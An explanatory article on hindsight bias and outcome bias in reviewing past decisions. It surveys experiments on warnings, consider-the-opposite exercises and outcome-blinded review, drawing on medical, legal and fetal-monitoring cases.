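# Procedural defences against hindsight in reviewing decisions: blinded review, records made beforehand and reconstruction

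## What does knowing the outcome do to a reviewer?

Procedural defences against hindsight are rules for reviewing a past decision fairly. They govern what the reviewer reads and in what order, what instructions come with the file, and what the decision maker must write down before anyone knows the result. They are needed because many reviews follow a bad outcome. A hospital committee looks at a treatment after the patient has died, a court hears a negligence claim after the injury, and an audit of an AI developer's safety decisions may begin with an incident. The reviewer then has outcome knowledge, which is knowledge of what happened after the decision, and the decision maker did not have it.

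Psychologists distinguish two effects of knowing the outcome. Hindsight bias is a reviewer's tendency to judge an outcome as more likely or foreseeable after learning that it occurred. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the quality of a decision differently depending on its result, even when the decision maker had the same information. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) count more than 800 scholarly papers that deal with hindsight bias, on topics from labour disputes to medical diagnosis.

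### The British-Gurkha experiment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiment in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted it as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The passage included facts that favoured each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats.

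Each student then divided 100% among four possible endings. One group saw only the passage. Four other groups saw the passage plus a sentence stating how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group, so that three of the four groups read a false report. Whichever ending a group read, its members rated that ending as likelier than students who had read none:

| Ending | Average probability from students who read no ending | Average probability from students who read this ending |
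|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each group had only twenty students, but the pattern held across six versions of the experiment, which also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave a higher probability to the ending they had read about, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

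The ending also changed which parts of the passage students thought relevant. They rated the relevance of the remark about officers learning caution on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.78 among those who read of a British victory, 4.11 among those who read of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 among those who read no ending. This may be the more damaging effect for a reviewer, because a thick file nearly always contains something that fits the outcome, and that item looks like a warning once the outcome is known.

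People who learn that something happened may be right to raise their estimate of its probability. As Fischhoff concedes, nobody can say what the true chance of a British victory was, and a person who learns how one war ended may have learned something real about such wars. The error appears when people claim to know how things looked beforehand. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 more students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They still rated the reported endings 9.2 points too high on average, hardly better than the original 10.8, although the Gurkha passage gave weak results this time. Another 94 students guessed the answers of fellow students who did not know the ending, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. This last task is close to a reviewer's job, which is to work out how a situation looked to someone else at the time.

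### The same decision with two different grades

A reviewer could judge the odds correctly and still treat the decision maker unfairly because of the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, designed five experiments to isolate this error. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition and has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students were told to judge the thinking behind the decision and rated it on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

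Stating the risk as 8% makes it possible to tell the two biases apart. Hindsight bias leads a reviewer who hears that the patient died to decide that the risk must have looked more like 20% at the time. With outcome bias, the reviewer accepts the 8% figure but still marks the physician down because the patient died. The two can combine in a real review, since a reviewer who has inflated the risk also has a reason to think worse of the person who took it.

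The students may not have believed the 8%, and may have suspected that the physician knew something more about this patient. Baron and Hershey addressed this by using money gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could know more. A man who passed up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from 30 to −30.

Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was, though. When a reviewer has little idea what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. Baron and Hershey accept this as a sensible first hypothesis after an event such as a space-shuttle accident. The inference weakens as the reviewer learns more of what the decision maker knew, and once the reviewer has all of that information, the result adds no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

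The original sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, replicated the study with 692 people online, each of whom read the bypass case with only one ending. The two groups' average ratings differed by 1.10 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and by 0.77 when the patient did. On this measure, Cohen's d, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Before rating, participants had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn their attention to the ending.

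In 1988 Baron and Hershey asked eight of their twenty students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no but still showed the bias. In the more recent study by Aiyer and colleagues, most participants said that outcomes should count. They gave a lower grade after a death at least partly on principle, so help with their reasoning would not remove the difference unless someone first told them which standard to apply. Only 44 participants thought that outcomes should not count, and they also showed the effect (d = 0.64).

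### How large the effect is, and whether professionals escape it

Two meta-analyses put the average size of hindsight bias between small and medium. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of .17, or about d = 0.35 by the usual conversion, which they called small. They estimated that the bias would change nobody's decisions in some conditions and those of 7% to 27% of people at most, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found d = 0.39 across 95 studies. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than roughly 65% of those who do not.

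Both teams found larger effects in studies that used almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are what reviewers handle, so the pooled figure may overstate the shift in a typical review. The figure also measures judgments of likelihood, and blame can shift a lot even when those judgments shift only a little.

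Direct replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, reran the experiment in which people try to answer as if they did not know the outcome. With 890 participants, they found an average d of 0.60. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, they also reran a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the first experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The atlas entry for Fischhoff's 1975 paper, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists another failure from 2024, but its subject and wording match the Brazilian study so closely that the two may share one data set.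 The size of the effect in this task is therefore unsettled, though the evidence that hindsight bias exists comes from a much wider body of experiments.

Knowing the outcome also affects people who assess others as part of their job. At the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners each marked six written cases, three with a good ending and three with a bad one. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version, but in the other has a clot and deteriorates. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, report an average mark of 6.26 out of 10 after good endings and 5.25 after bad ones, where the Dutch pass mark is 6.

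The trainee made the same oversight in both versions of the case, so the lower mark may well be the more deserved one. Outcome bias can excuse a careless decision as easily as it can condemn a sound one. About 97% of the supervisors' remarks concerned the diagnostic process and almost none concerned the outcome, even though bad outcomes drew about 31% more negative remarks. Someone reading those remarks would see sensible points about clinical reasoning and could not tell that the outcome had affected the mark. The gap in marks did not change when the supervisors scored the cases again after writing their feedback. The cases were invented and the supervisors came from a single teaching centre, and a supervisor who knows the trainee might behave differently.

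The Rotterdam study had no version without an ending, so it could not show whether good endings raised the marks or bad endings lowered them. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) included a version without an ending and measured both hindsight and outcome bias in 191 Dutch doctors. In a case of abdominal pain, doctors who read no ending put the chance of a bad outcome at 14.9%, and 84% of them called the care adequate. Doctors who read that the patient had done badly put the chance at 32.4%, and only 44% called the care adequate. A good ending barely changed the share who called the care adequate, which was 88%. In a chest-pain case with deliberately poor care, however, a good ending raised that share from 8% to 24%.

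Neither bias appeared in a headache case where the care was excellent. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors recognised the bad outcome as rare whichever ending they read. Knowing the outcome seems to affect reviewers less when the care leaves little to criticise. This offers little reassurance in practice, because contested decisions are the ones that come up for review.

### Why the earlier view is hard to recover

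Fischhoff thought hindsight bias arises because people who learn an outcome immediately fit it into everything else they know about the case. Roese and Vohs call this knowledge updating. Learning the outcome strengthens memories that agree with it and leaves conflicting ones inactive, so a reviewer who later tries to recover the earlier view can retrieve less of it. This is close to ordinary learning. In 2023 Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found that hindsight bias went together with better estimates about new objects of the same kind. A later study, *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, set out to replicate this result. If the bias is a by-product of useful learning, that would help explain why people cannot switch it off at will.

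Besides updating their beliefs, people explain the outcome with a causal story that leads up to it. The more coherent the story, the more inevitable the outcome seems. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost.

People also mistake the ease of explaining an outcome for its likelihood. In experiments that Roese and Vohs review, participants had to produce either two or ten explanations of what had happened. Those who produced two showed more hindsight bias. Producing ten was hard, and that difficulty made the event feel less foreseeable. The effect disappeared when the experimenters led people to attribute the difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting.

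Outcome bias has a partly separate source. When a patient dies in surgery, people pay more attention to the risk of death as a reason not to operate. Baron and Hershey found some evidence that this shift in attention affected ratings of physicians, though not of patients who had made the same choice. They also suspect that people are used to judging decisions by their results, which is a decent rule of thumb in daily life, and carry the habit over to cases where they already have all the facts.

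### The at-the-time standard

To be fair to the decision maker, a reviewer should judge a decision only by what the decision maker knew, or could reasonably have found out, when deciding. This is called an at-the-time standard, and according to Roese and Vohs, the law of many nations holds defendants to such a standard. They give the example of a physician who sees nothing in an X-ray that looks clean to the unaided eye. A later X-ray plainly shows a tumour, and a second physician testifies that the first should have spotted it. Whoever treats the patient now should use the later X-ray, but a reviewer should not use it to judge the physician who had only the earlier one.

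The standard "could reasonably have found out" is difficult to apply because a reviewer has to decide which signs deserved a closer look, and Fischhoff's students judged this differently once they had read an ending. A reviewer acting in good faith can still expect the decision maker to have noticed something that stands out only when the outcome is known.

A procedure can intervene at four points. It can address the reviewer's thinking, through a warning or an exercise. It can limit the information the reviewer receives, above all by withholding the outcome, so that the updating never starts. It can have decision makers write down their reasons and the risks they expect before the outcome is known. Or it can have investigators reconstruct the earlier situation as the people in it saw it. Fischhoff's students mostly failed when they tried to disregard the outcome, which suggests that relying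 on the reviewer's thinking alone may not be enough. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might have one.

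## Does it help to warn reviewers or ask them to consider the opposite?

The easiest defence against hindsight to set up is a paragraph at the top of the reviewer's instructions. Whoever runs the review can use it to explain the bias, tell the reviewer to disregard what happened, or set a short exercise in imagining other outcomes. The reviewer still knows the actual outcome, so the paragraph helps only if people can correct their own thinking once they know about the bias.

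### Warnings and appeals to try harder

Fischhoff (1976), *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, reported an early test a year after the British-Gurkha paper. It used questions from almanacs and encyclopedias, each with two possible answers, such as whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. People who had to work out the answer for themselves gave the correct one, Chinese, a 13% chance on average. People who saw the correct answer and tried to respond as if they had not seen it gave it 32%.

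In the last of the three experiments, 109 people worked through 27 questions of this kind with the correct answer already circled, again trying to respond as they would have without the circle. One group got no further advice. Another read that their responses were extremely important and that they should give the task as much attention as they could. The third read a description of the bias, with a worked example, and a request to do everything they could to avoid it. They read that the bias occurs because people who know the right answer find it hard to imagine believing the wrong one. They were also advised to recall any reasons in favour of the wrong answer, look for ways it might have fitted what they knew, and be careful not to overcorrect.

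The advice made no difference. People who had not seen the answers gave the correct ones an average probability of 52.6%. Among those who had seen them, the group without advice thought they would have given 62.2%, the group asked to concentrate 61.8%, and the group given the full warning 63.1%. Each group had fewer than forty members, who chose their sessions by convenience, and trivia questions tend to produce more hindsight bias than case histories do. Still, the warned group's average was slightly further from 52.6% than that of the group without advice.

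Fischhoff attributed the warning's failure to knowledge updating, which the warning did not undo. It addressed only one by-product of that updating, the greater difficulty of recalling reasons for the wrong answer.

*Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) recounts a more general obstacle that the psychologists Wilson and Brekke described in 1994. To correct a bias by effort, a person must want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust by the right amount. A warning can supply the motive and the direction. But the size varies between cases and between people, and nobody can sense it in their own judgement, so a warned reviewer has to guess how much to adjust.

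### Telling jurors to disregard the outcome

Courts face this problem in nearly every negligence case, and a judge can give jurors a direct order about it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested such an order in a setting much closer to a real review than a list of trivia questions. Their 76 participants, all Stanford undergraduates, listened to a half-hour recording with slides about a drawbridge in Duluth. Six witnesses testified about the risk that ice or debris would catch under the bridge in winter and cause a flood. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge, but would cost $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring an operator was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

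Some participants heard the evidence as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator, and only 24% (6 of 25) voted to do so. Others heard almost the same testimony as jurors in a case where the city had decided against hiring an operator and a flood had then damaged a bakery. Among the jurors, 57.7% (15 of 26) found the city negligent and held it liable.

A third group heard the trial with extra instructions. Before the testimony, the judge asked them to consider how the events leading to the accident could have turned out differently. The defence lawyer invited them to imagine that no flood had occurred and to think of the waste of paying someone to sit in a booth all winter. At the end, the judge reminded them that hindsight is always perfect and asked them to think of all the ways the event might have happened differently or not at all. Of this group, 56.0% (14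 of 25) found the city liable.

The groups had only about 25 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 15 or 20 percentage points, although the observed difference was under two. Sitting on a committee is also a different task from sitting on a jury, which may explain part of the gap between the planners and the jurors. But the judge had told even the ordinary jurors to assess the probability of a flood from the information available when the city made its decision, "not as of now". This was the correct legal test, and they also heard a clear numerical threshold, but most of them still found against the city.

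Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the jurors may have missed or ignored the extra instructions during a long trial. They also note that participants had to state their reasons in the experiments where imagining alternatives had worked, whereas nobody checked whether these jurors had thought of any alternatives.

A warning also failed in a study of patent decisions. An invention qualifies for a patent only if it was not obvious at the time, but jurors always decide this after they have seen the invention. In 2006 Mandel told mock jurors to avoid hindsight and not to consider the inventor's solution, or even the fact that the inventor had found one. Conklin (2022) reports in *I Knew It All Along* that this instruction did not reduce the bias. Conklin also mentions research in which people who were supposed to ignore a piece of information relied on it more.

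Clarkson, Emby and Watt had more success in 2002 with jurors' judgments of an auditor. They compared a weak and a strong instruction, and Conklin reprints both. The weak one defined hindsight bias and mentioned that researchers had found it in jurors' evaluations of auditors, but it had no effect. The strong one began with the same words, then added that jurors have information the auditor lacked, such as news that a recession had deepened or that someone had brought an unexpected lawsuit. It ended by calling the use of such information against the auditor "certainly inappropriate and unfair". This version reduced the effect of the outcome on jurors' judgments.

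The added sentences name the information that is off limits and state that using it is wrong, but they give no technique for thinking differently. Most participants in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues counted outcomes on principle. A strong instruction could change such people's grades without helping them to see the risk as the auditor had seen it. It would probably have less effect on people who already accept that outcomes should not count.

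### Two recent experiments in which an instruction worked

Weber and colleagues gave participants a half-page summary about a young man who had served his sentence for murdering his mother. The summary portrayed him as a rather low risk. Participants rated the risk, at the time of his release, that he would reoffend, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some also read that he had gone on to commit a violent offence. Others read this along with an explicit order to ignore it, because nobody could have known it at the time of the assessment. The 52 novices were first-year psychology students, and the 49 experts were psychologists and psychiatrists who worked regularly with offenders.

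| Participants | Average rating without the outcome | Average rating with the outcome | Average rating with the outcome and an order to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57.4 (17 people) | 78.5 (19 people) | 63.9 (16 people) |
| Experts | 44.6 (14 people) | 49.7 (22 people) | 45.2 (13 people) |

Knowing about the new offence raised the novices' ratings by about 21 points, and the order removed roughly two thirds of that increase, leaving a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Novices who knew the outcome agreed far more closely (a standard deviation of 12.2) than those who did not (20.6), but under the order the standard deviation rose to 21.9. This is some sign that the order did more than make everyone lower their ratings by a few points. It also means that agreement among reviewers who know the outcome is poor evidence that they are right.

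The experts showed no significant hindsight bias, so there was none for the order to correct. Weber and colleagues suggest that forensic specialists learn to resist the bias because colleagues, lawyers and judges regularly challenge their assessments. About 85% of the experts said they were aware of cognitive bias in forensic work, against 37% of the novices. But with only 14 experts in one group and 22 in the other, the study could have missed a true effect of 15 points or more. The Dutch doctors and clinical supervisors described earlier were also not immune to the bias.

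The order worked here, when a judge's instructions had failed in the drawbridge trial, because it came just as participants made their rating, concerned one specific fact and gave a reason for leaving that fact out. The case was also only half a page long, so readers had few details to reinterpret in light of the outcome, whereas the jurors already knew about the flood when they heard six witnesses describe ice, barges and water levels. Real reviews are more like the trial in this respect. The results come from a single case summary, and Weber and colleagues call them preliminary.

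Conklin thinks earlier jury instructions failed because jurors heard them only after taking in the case. In his experiment, 132 people recruited online read about either a prank that gave an elderly man a heart attack or a political speech followed by the killing of two congressmen. Before reading the case, half were told that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of something they know has happened, and to try to view the facts as someone who did not know the outcome would. On average, this half put the likelihood that the defendant's behaviour would lead to injury at 41.9%, compared with 56.0% for the others. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference was statistically significant for the prank (p = 0.018) but not for the speech (p = 0.073).

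The experiment had no group that read the cases without the outcome, so the right figure is unknown. If people unaware of the injuries would have said 50%, the warning made participants overcorrect; if they would have said 20%, it removed less than half of the bias. Participants also knew from the warning that their estimates were likely to be too high, so they could comply simply by giving a lower number. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because Fischhoff's participants read their detailed warning before they saw any of the 27 questions, and it did not reduce their bias.

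### Making reviewers find reasons for another outcome

Consider-the-opposite is an instruction to think of reasons why the outcome might have been different. In theory it should work better than a warning, because it gives reviewers something specific to do and helps them recall the kind of information that is hard to recall once they know the outcome. Fischhoff recommended a version of it in 1976, after his own warning had failed. He advised people to ask, when they receive a piece of information, whether they would have believed the opposite, but admitted he had no evidence that this worked.

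In Slovic and Fischhoff's 1977 experiments, participants judged how predictable the results of scientific studies had been. Those who knew a result tended to feel that they would have expected it, but the effect shrank when participants had to consider how the research could otherwise have turned out. The failed warning had also included advice to consider how the wrong answer might have fitted, but people could read that advice without following it.

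Lord, Lepper and Preston found the same contrast in 1984 with a different bias, the tendency to read mixed evidence as support for what one already believes. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies on whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one that it doesn't. People usually find fault with the study they dislike and come away more convinced of their view. Asking the students to be as objective as possible did not prevent this, but it helped to have them ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

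This question is easy to adapt to reviewing decisions. Someone who finds a medical examination careless could ask whether it would have looked careless if the patient had recovered. This directly targets outcome bias, whereas searching for other possible endings targets judgments of how likely the outcome was. The death-penalty experiment did not test the question as a remedy for outcome bias, though Kneer and Skoczeń have since tried something similar by showing reviewers both endings.

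In 1988, Arkes, Faust, Guilmette and Hart tested the exercise on 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis without knowing which was correct. Others were told the supposedly correct diagnosis and asked what probabilities they would have given if they had been making the original diagnosis. Some in each group also had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be correct. Among those told the diagnosis, fewer showed hindsight bias if they had written reasons.

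This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who runs a professional review, because the participants were specialists working on a case from their own field and the exercise took only a few minutes. The bias became less frequent but did not disappear. The researchers supplied the other diagnoses, so participants only had to find a reason for each, whereas a reviewer of an accident or a failed project usually has to think of the alternative outcomes as well.

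Results with other professionals have been mixed. *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (1997), by Anderson, Jennings and colleagues, tested more than one remedy on judges. One brought their ratings of the auditor to essentially the level given by judges who read no outcome. Conklin reports that coming up with alternative outcomes made no difference to the judges, so that was not the remedy that worked. In a 1994 experiment by Lowe and Reckers, however, mock jurors showed less bias when they had to rank the likelihood of alternative outcomes.

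*Debiasing the Hindsight Bias* describes an experiment in South Korea in which certified public accountants judged whether a company could stay in business. Some first worked through a scenario that made them think about how events might have gone better. They still showed hindsight bias, but less than the others, partly because they were less inclined to favour information that confirmed what they already thought. An experiment with students, who thought about how events might have gone worse, gave similar results.

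Conklin considers written exercises impractical in court because a lawyer is unlikely to get permission to give jurors one. But a hospital committee or an audit team can add a box for alternative outcomes to its review form and require reviewers to fill it in.

### When searching for alternatives backfires

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) tested whether listing more reasons for a different outcome helps more, using a shortened version of the British-Gurkha passage. In the second experiment, 79 students estimated the probability that one side would win. Some didn't know the outcome. Others had read who won and were asked to answer as if they hadn't. Some of this second group first had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

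| What students knew and did | Average probability given to the outcome they read, or to one side's victory if they read none |
|---|---|
| Read no outcome | 48.3% |
| Read the outcome and listed no alternatives | 58.2% |
| Read the outcome and listed two alternatives | 54.3% |
| Read the outcome and tried to list ten alternatives | 68.0% |

Knowing the outcome raised the estimate by about 10 points. Trying to list ten alternatives doubled the increase to about 20 points, even though the students had just written down many more ways the war could have gone differently, 8.8 on average.

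There is only weak evidence that listing two alternatives helps. Students who did so averaged 4 points lower than students who listed none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average was also not significantly higher than that of students who didn't know the outcome. Sanna and colleagues treat this second comparison as a sign that listing two alternatives reduced the bias. But the group's average fell between the other two and didn't differ reliably from either, so the exercise could just as well have had no effect.

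In the first experiment, some of the 56 students listed ways to reach the ending that had not happened. Those who listed two gave that ending a 44.7% chance, and those who tried to list ten gave it 24.1%. Students who did not know the outcome gave one side's victory a 55.2% chance.

The proposed explanation is that people draw conclusions from how hard it is to think of something, as well as from what they think of. In a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and others, people who had to recall twelve occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six. The seventh or eighth example is hard to find, and people take the difficulty as a sign that there are few. A reviewer who struggles to find a ninth way for the Gurkhas to win may similarly conclude that they never had much of a chance. The students who tried to list ten did rate the task as harder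 (a median of 6 on a seven-point scale, against 3), and those who found it harder gave the actual outcome a higher probability.

This is the reverse of the finding that people who struggled to produce ten explanations of an outcome thought it less foreseeable. Sanna and Schwarz later combined the two findings in *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment*, arguing that the size of hindsight bias depends on how easily the known outcome and its alternatives come to mind.

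The difficulty of thinking of reasons may not fully explain the backfire. People struggling for a ninth reason tend to write poor ones. One student, for example, suggested that the Gurkhas could have tried to assassinate British commanders. Someone who reads back a list of poor reasons has sensible grounds to think the alternative unlikely, however hard the list was to write. In the assertiveness experiment, Schwarz and his co-authors separated the two explanations by letting people blame the difficulty on distracting background music, which reversed the result. The backfire experiments with the British-Gurkha passage included no such check.

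A more serious reason for caution is that Lawrence Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another researcher, Uri Simonsohn, raised questions about statistical patterns in his work. The Ann Arbor Chronicle's *UM* (2012), which summarises a report in *Nature*, says that Sanna asked one journal to retract three of his papers. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* puts the total at eight retractions, which do not include the backfire paper.

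In a 2021 Replication Index post, *Aber bitte ohne Sanna*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack examined nine effects from Sanna's unretracted papers on ease of thinking, including both backfire experiments. All nine were larger than one standard deviation, whereas a meta-analysis of the wider literature found a typical effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Schimmack knew of no credible replication and thinks nobody should cite these papers as evidence. Schwarz replied in a comment that he had not been present when the hindsight experiments were run, but that their pattern agrees with many other studies and he sees no reason it should not replicate.

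Both may be partly right. Laboratories with no connection to Sanna have found evidence that people read meaning into mental effort, but the claim that a long list of alternatives doubles hindsight bias depends on these experiments. The findings about ten explanations are probably open to the same doubt, since Schimmack's list includes two more papers by Sanna and Schwarz on hindsight. The doubt makes little practical difference to someone designing a review form, because asking for one or two alternatives is quicker than asking for ten, and nothing in this research suggests that a longer list would help more.

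### Does practice carry over to new cases?

An organisation might prefer to train its reviewers once and have them consider other outcomes from then on without a reminder. *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes*, by Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues, describes an experiment on this question. Participants read short summaries of five psychology studies. Some estimated a result, wrote down possible causes and then learned the true figure. Others saw the true figure from the start and said what they would have estimated. A week later, everyone worked on new studies, to test whether they would consider alternative causes unprompted. The published abstract gives the design but no results.

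Other evidence on lasting effects is thin. According to Weber and colleagues, more than 90% of earlier research on correcting cognitive biases stopped after a single session, and biases that an exercise has reduced tend to return unless people repeat it. They also mention a 2023 study by Scurich and others in which specialised training did not reduce hindsight bias among lay adults. Until someone shows that the habit lasts, it seems safer to include the exercise in every review than to rely on a course reviewers took the year before.

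### What a review panel can expect

A panel should still state in writing that reviewers are to judge the decision by what was known at the time. Otherwise some reviewers will count the outcome because they believe it should matter, and the auditor experiment suggests that a firm statement can change what they do. The statement should name the facts the decision maker did not have and explain why using them would be unfair, since general warnings about hindsight bias have mostly not worked well. Putting the statement both before the file and next to the rating takes almost no extra work, although no experiment has directly compared the two positions.

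The panel can then ask each reviewer to write down, before giving a rating, one or two other ways events could have gone and a reason from the file for each. It would help if the person preparing the file supplied the alternatives, as the researchers did for the neuropsychologists. On present evidence, this should reduce the bias in some reviewers but not in others. The results from the drawbridge jurors suggest that the panel should not expect much more in a long, detailed case, particularly if nobody asks to see the written reasons.

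Reviewers who have read the warning and completed the exercise may also wrongly believe they are being fair, and may defend their ratings more confidently because of the effort they made. To tell whether the instructions worked, the panel would need ratings of the same decision from people who never learned the outcome. If it can get those ratings, it might do better to use those people as its reviewers.

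## What changes when reviewers are not told how the case ended?

In outcome-blinded review, the reviewers do not know what followed the decision. They have no outcome to disregard, so the method does not depend on their noticing or correcting their own bias. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals keep a lot of what clinicians looked at when they decided. An X-ray looks the same years later, so researchers can show it to reviewers with and without telling them the outcome, then compare their judgements.

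If reviewers who are not told the outcome reach different verdicts from those who are, blinding has changed the verdicts. This does not show that the blinded verdicts are more accurate or that later patients receive better care, and far fewer studies have examined those two questions.

### Fetal heart tracings

During labour, staff often record the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions on a continuous trace called a cardiotocograph. Some patterns, such as repeated drops in heart rate, can mean the baby is short of oxygen and needs to be delivered quickly. When a baby is born in poor condition, reviewers go back to the trace to judge whether someone should have acted sooner.

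In *Interpreting the fetal heart rate tracing*, Zain, Wright and colleagues (1998) took ten real labours in which the obstetrician had to choose between delivering the baby and waiting. For each they made a sham version with the same history and tracing but the opposite outcome for the baby. Thirty-six obstetricians, who did not know the purpose of the study, each judged both versions of two cases, a month apart. When told that the baby had done badly, they were more likely to see evidence of oxygen shortage in the tracing (p = 0.007) and to say that the treating obstetrician had made the wrong decision (p < 0.001).

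When a reviewer condemned a decision in one version of the case and accepted it in the other, one of the two verdicts must have been wrong. But every reviewer read an ending, so the experiment cannot show whether a blinded reviewer would have agreed with the harsher verdict or the more lenient one.

A larger experiment did include blinded readings. Reif, Schott and colleagues (2016), in *Does knowledge of fetal outcome influence the interpretation of intrapartum cardiotocography*, asked 123 professionals at seven European university hospitals to classify 42 tracings and recommend what to do. Two months later, 93 of them read the same tracings in a different order, this time with the pH of the blood in the baby's umbilical artery. A low pH means the blood was acidic, a sign of oxygen shortage.

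| pH at birth | Judgment | Share of readings without the pH | Share of readings with the pH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.05 or lower | Tracing is normal | 8.8% | 2.1% |
| 7.05 or lower | Tracing is pathological | 44.7% | 67.5% |
| 7.05 or lower | No attention needed | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| 7.05 or lower | Quickly reverse the cause or deliver at once | 42.1% | 71.7% |
| 7.06 to 7.19 | Tracing is normal | 22.4% | 14.4% |
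| 7.20 or higher | Tracing is pathological | 23.4% | 14.1% |

Everyone read the tracings blind first and with the pH second, so the order might explain some of the change. People may have become stricter with practice, for example, and 30 of the original participants did not take part in the second round. But a general drift should move all the judgments in the same direction, whereas the share of pathological readings rose by 23 percentage points for the babies in the worst condition and fell by 9 points for those in good condition. That difference is hard to explain except by the pH.

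The order of the rounds may still matter for the finer details. In an earlier experiment with the same two rounds, five experienced obstetricians read 40 tracings, half from babies with a pH below 7.05 and half from babies with a pH above 7.20. In the second round, when they knew the pH, they classified more of the low-pH group as pathological. They also reported reduced variability, an unusually flat heart rate that counts as a warning sign, more often in both groups. Learning that a baby's pH was above 7.20 should hardly make its tracing look worse, so some answers probably changed simply because the obstetricians were reading the tracings again.

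An experiment can avoid the problem by assigning endings at random. Van Sassen and colleagues did this with the Rotterdam supervisors, who still gave lower marks after bad outcomes.

Clinicians also disagree with their own earlier readings when they learn nothing new. Farquhar, Armstrong and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician Identification of Birth Asphyxia Using Intrapartum Cardiotocography*, had ten obstetricians and midwives reread 30 tracings after a year, without telling them any outcomes. They gave the same overall opinion as before in 63% to 93% of cases, depending on the person. A review of the research, *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*, also reports marked variation within and between readers. So when one reviewer changes a verdict after hearing the outcome, nobody can be sure that the outcome was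 the reason. Random disagreement does not explain the pattern in Reif's results, though, because it would not favour harsher readings for sick babies and milder ones for healthy babies.

### What a blinded panel can say about the original decision

Without the pH, Reif's participants recommended urgent action in only 42.1% of readings for the babies in the worst condition. A midwife or doctor who saw such a tracing and did not intervene would therefore have acted as many qualified colleagues would have. When the participants knew the pH, they recommended urgent action in 71.7% of readings, which would have made the same midwife or doctor look like an exception.

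Farquhar and colleagues set out to measure this in real cases that had already had an ordinary review. New Zealand's national committee on deaths and injuries around birth had examined the care of babies who developed moderate or severe neonatal encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function in the first week of life. The reviewers found that staff had often misread the tracings or failed to act on them, but acknowledged that they could not assess the tracings fairly because they knew what had happened to the babies.

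Farquhar's team mixed tracings from 35 of these babies with 105 from babies born healthy. Five midwives and five obstetricians read a one-hour segment of each, which ended about an hour before the birth. The researchers described the task as a quality-improvement project and did not mention encephalopathy. On average, the assessors called 75% of the affected babies' tracings abnormal but recommended immediate action (a blood sample from the baby or an immediate delivery) for 41%. For the healthy babies, the figures were 33% and 13%.

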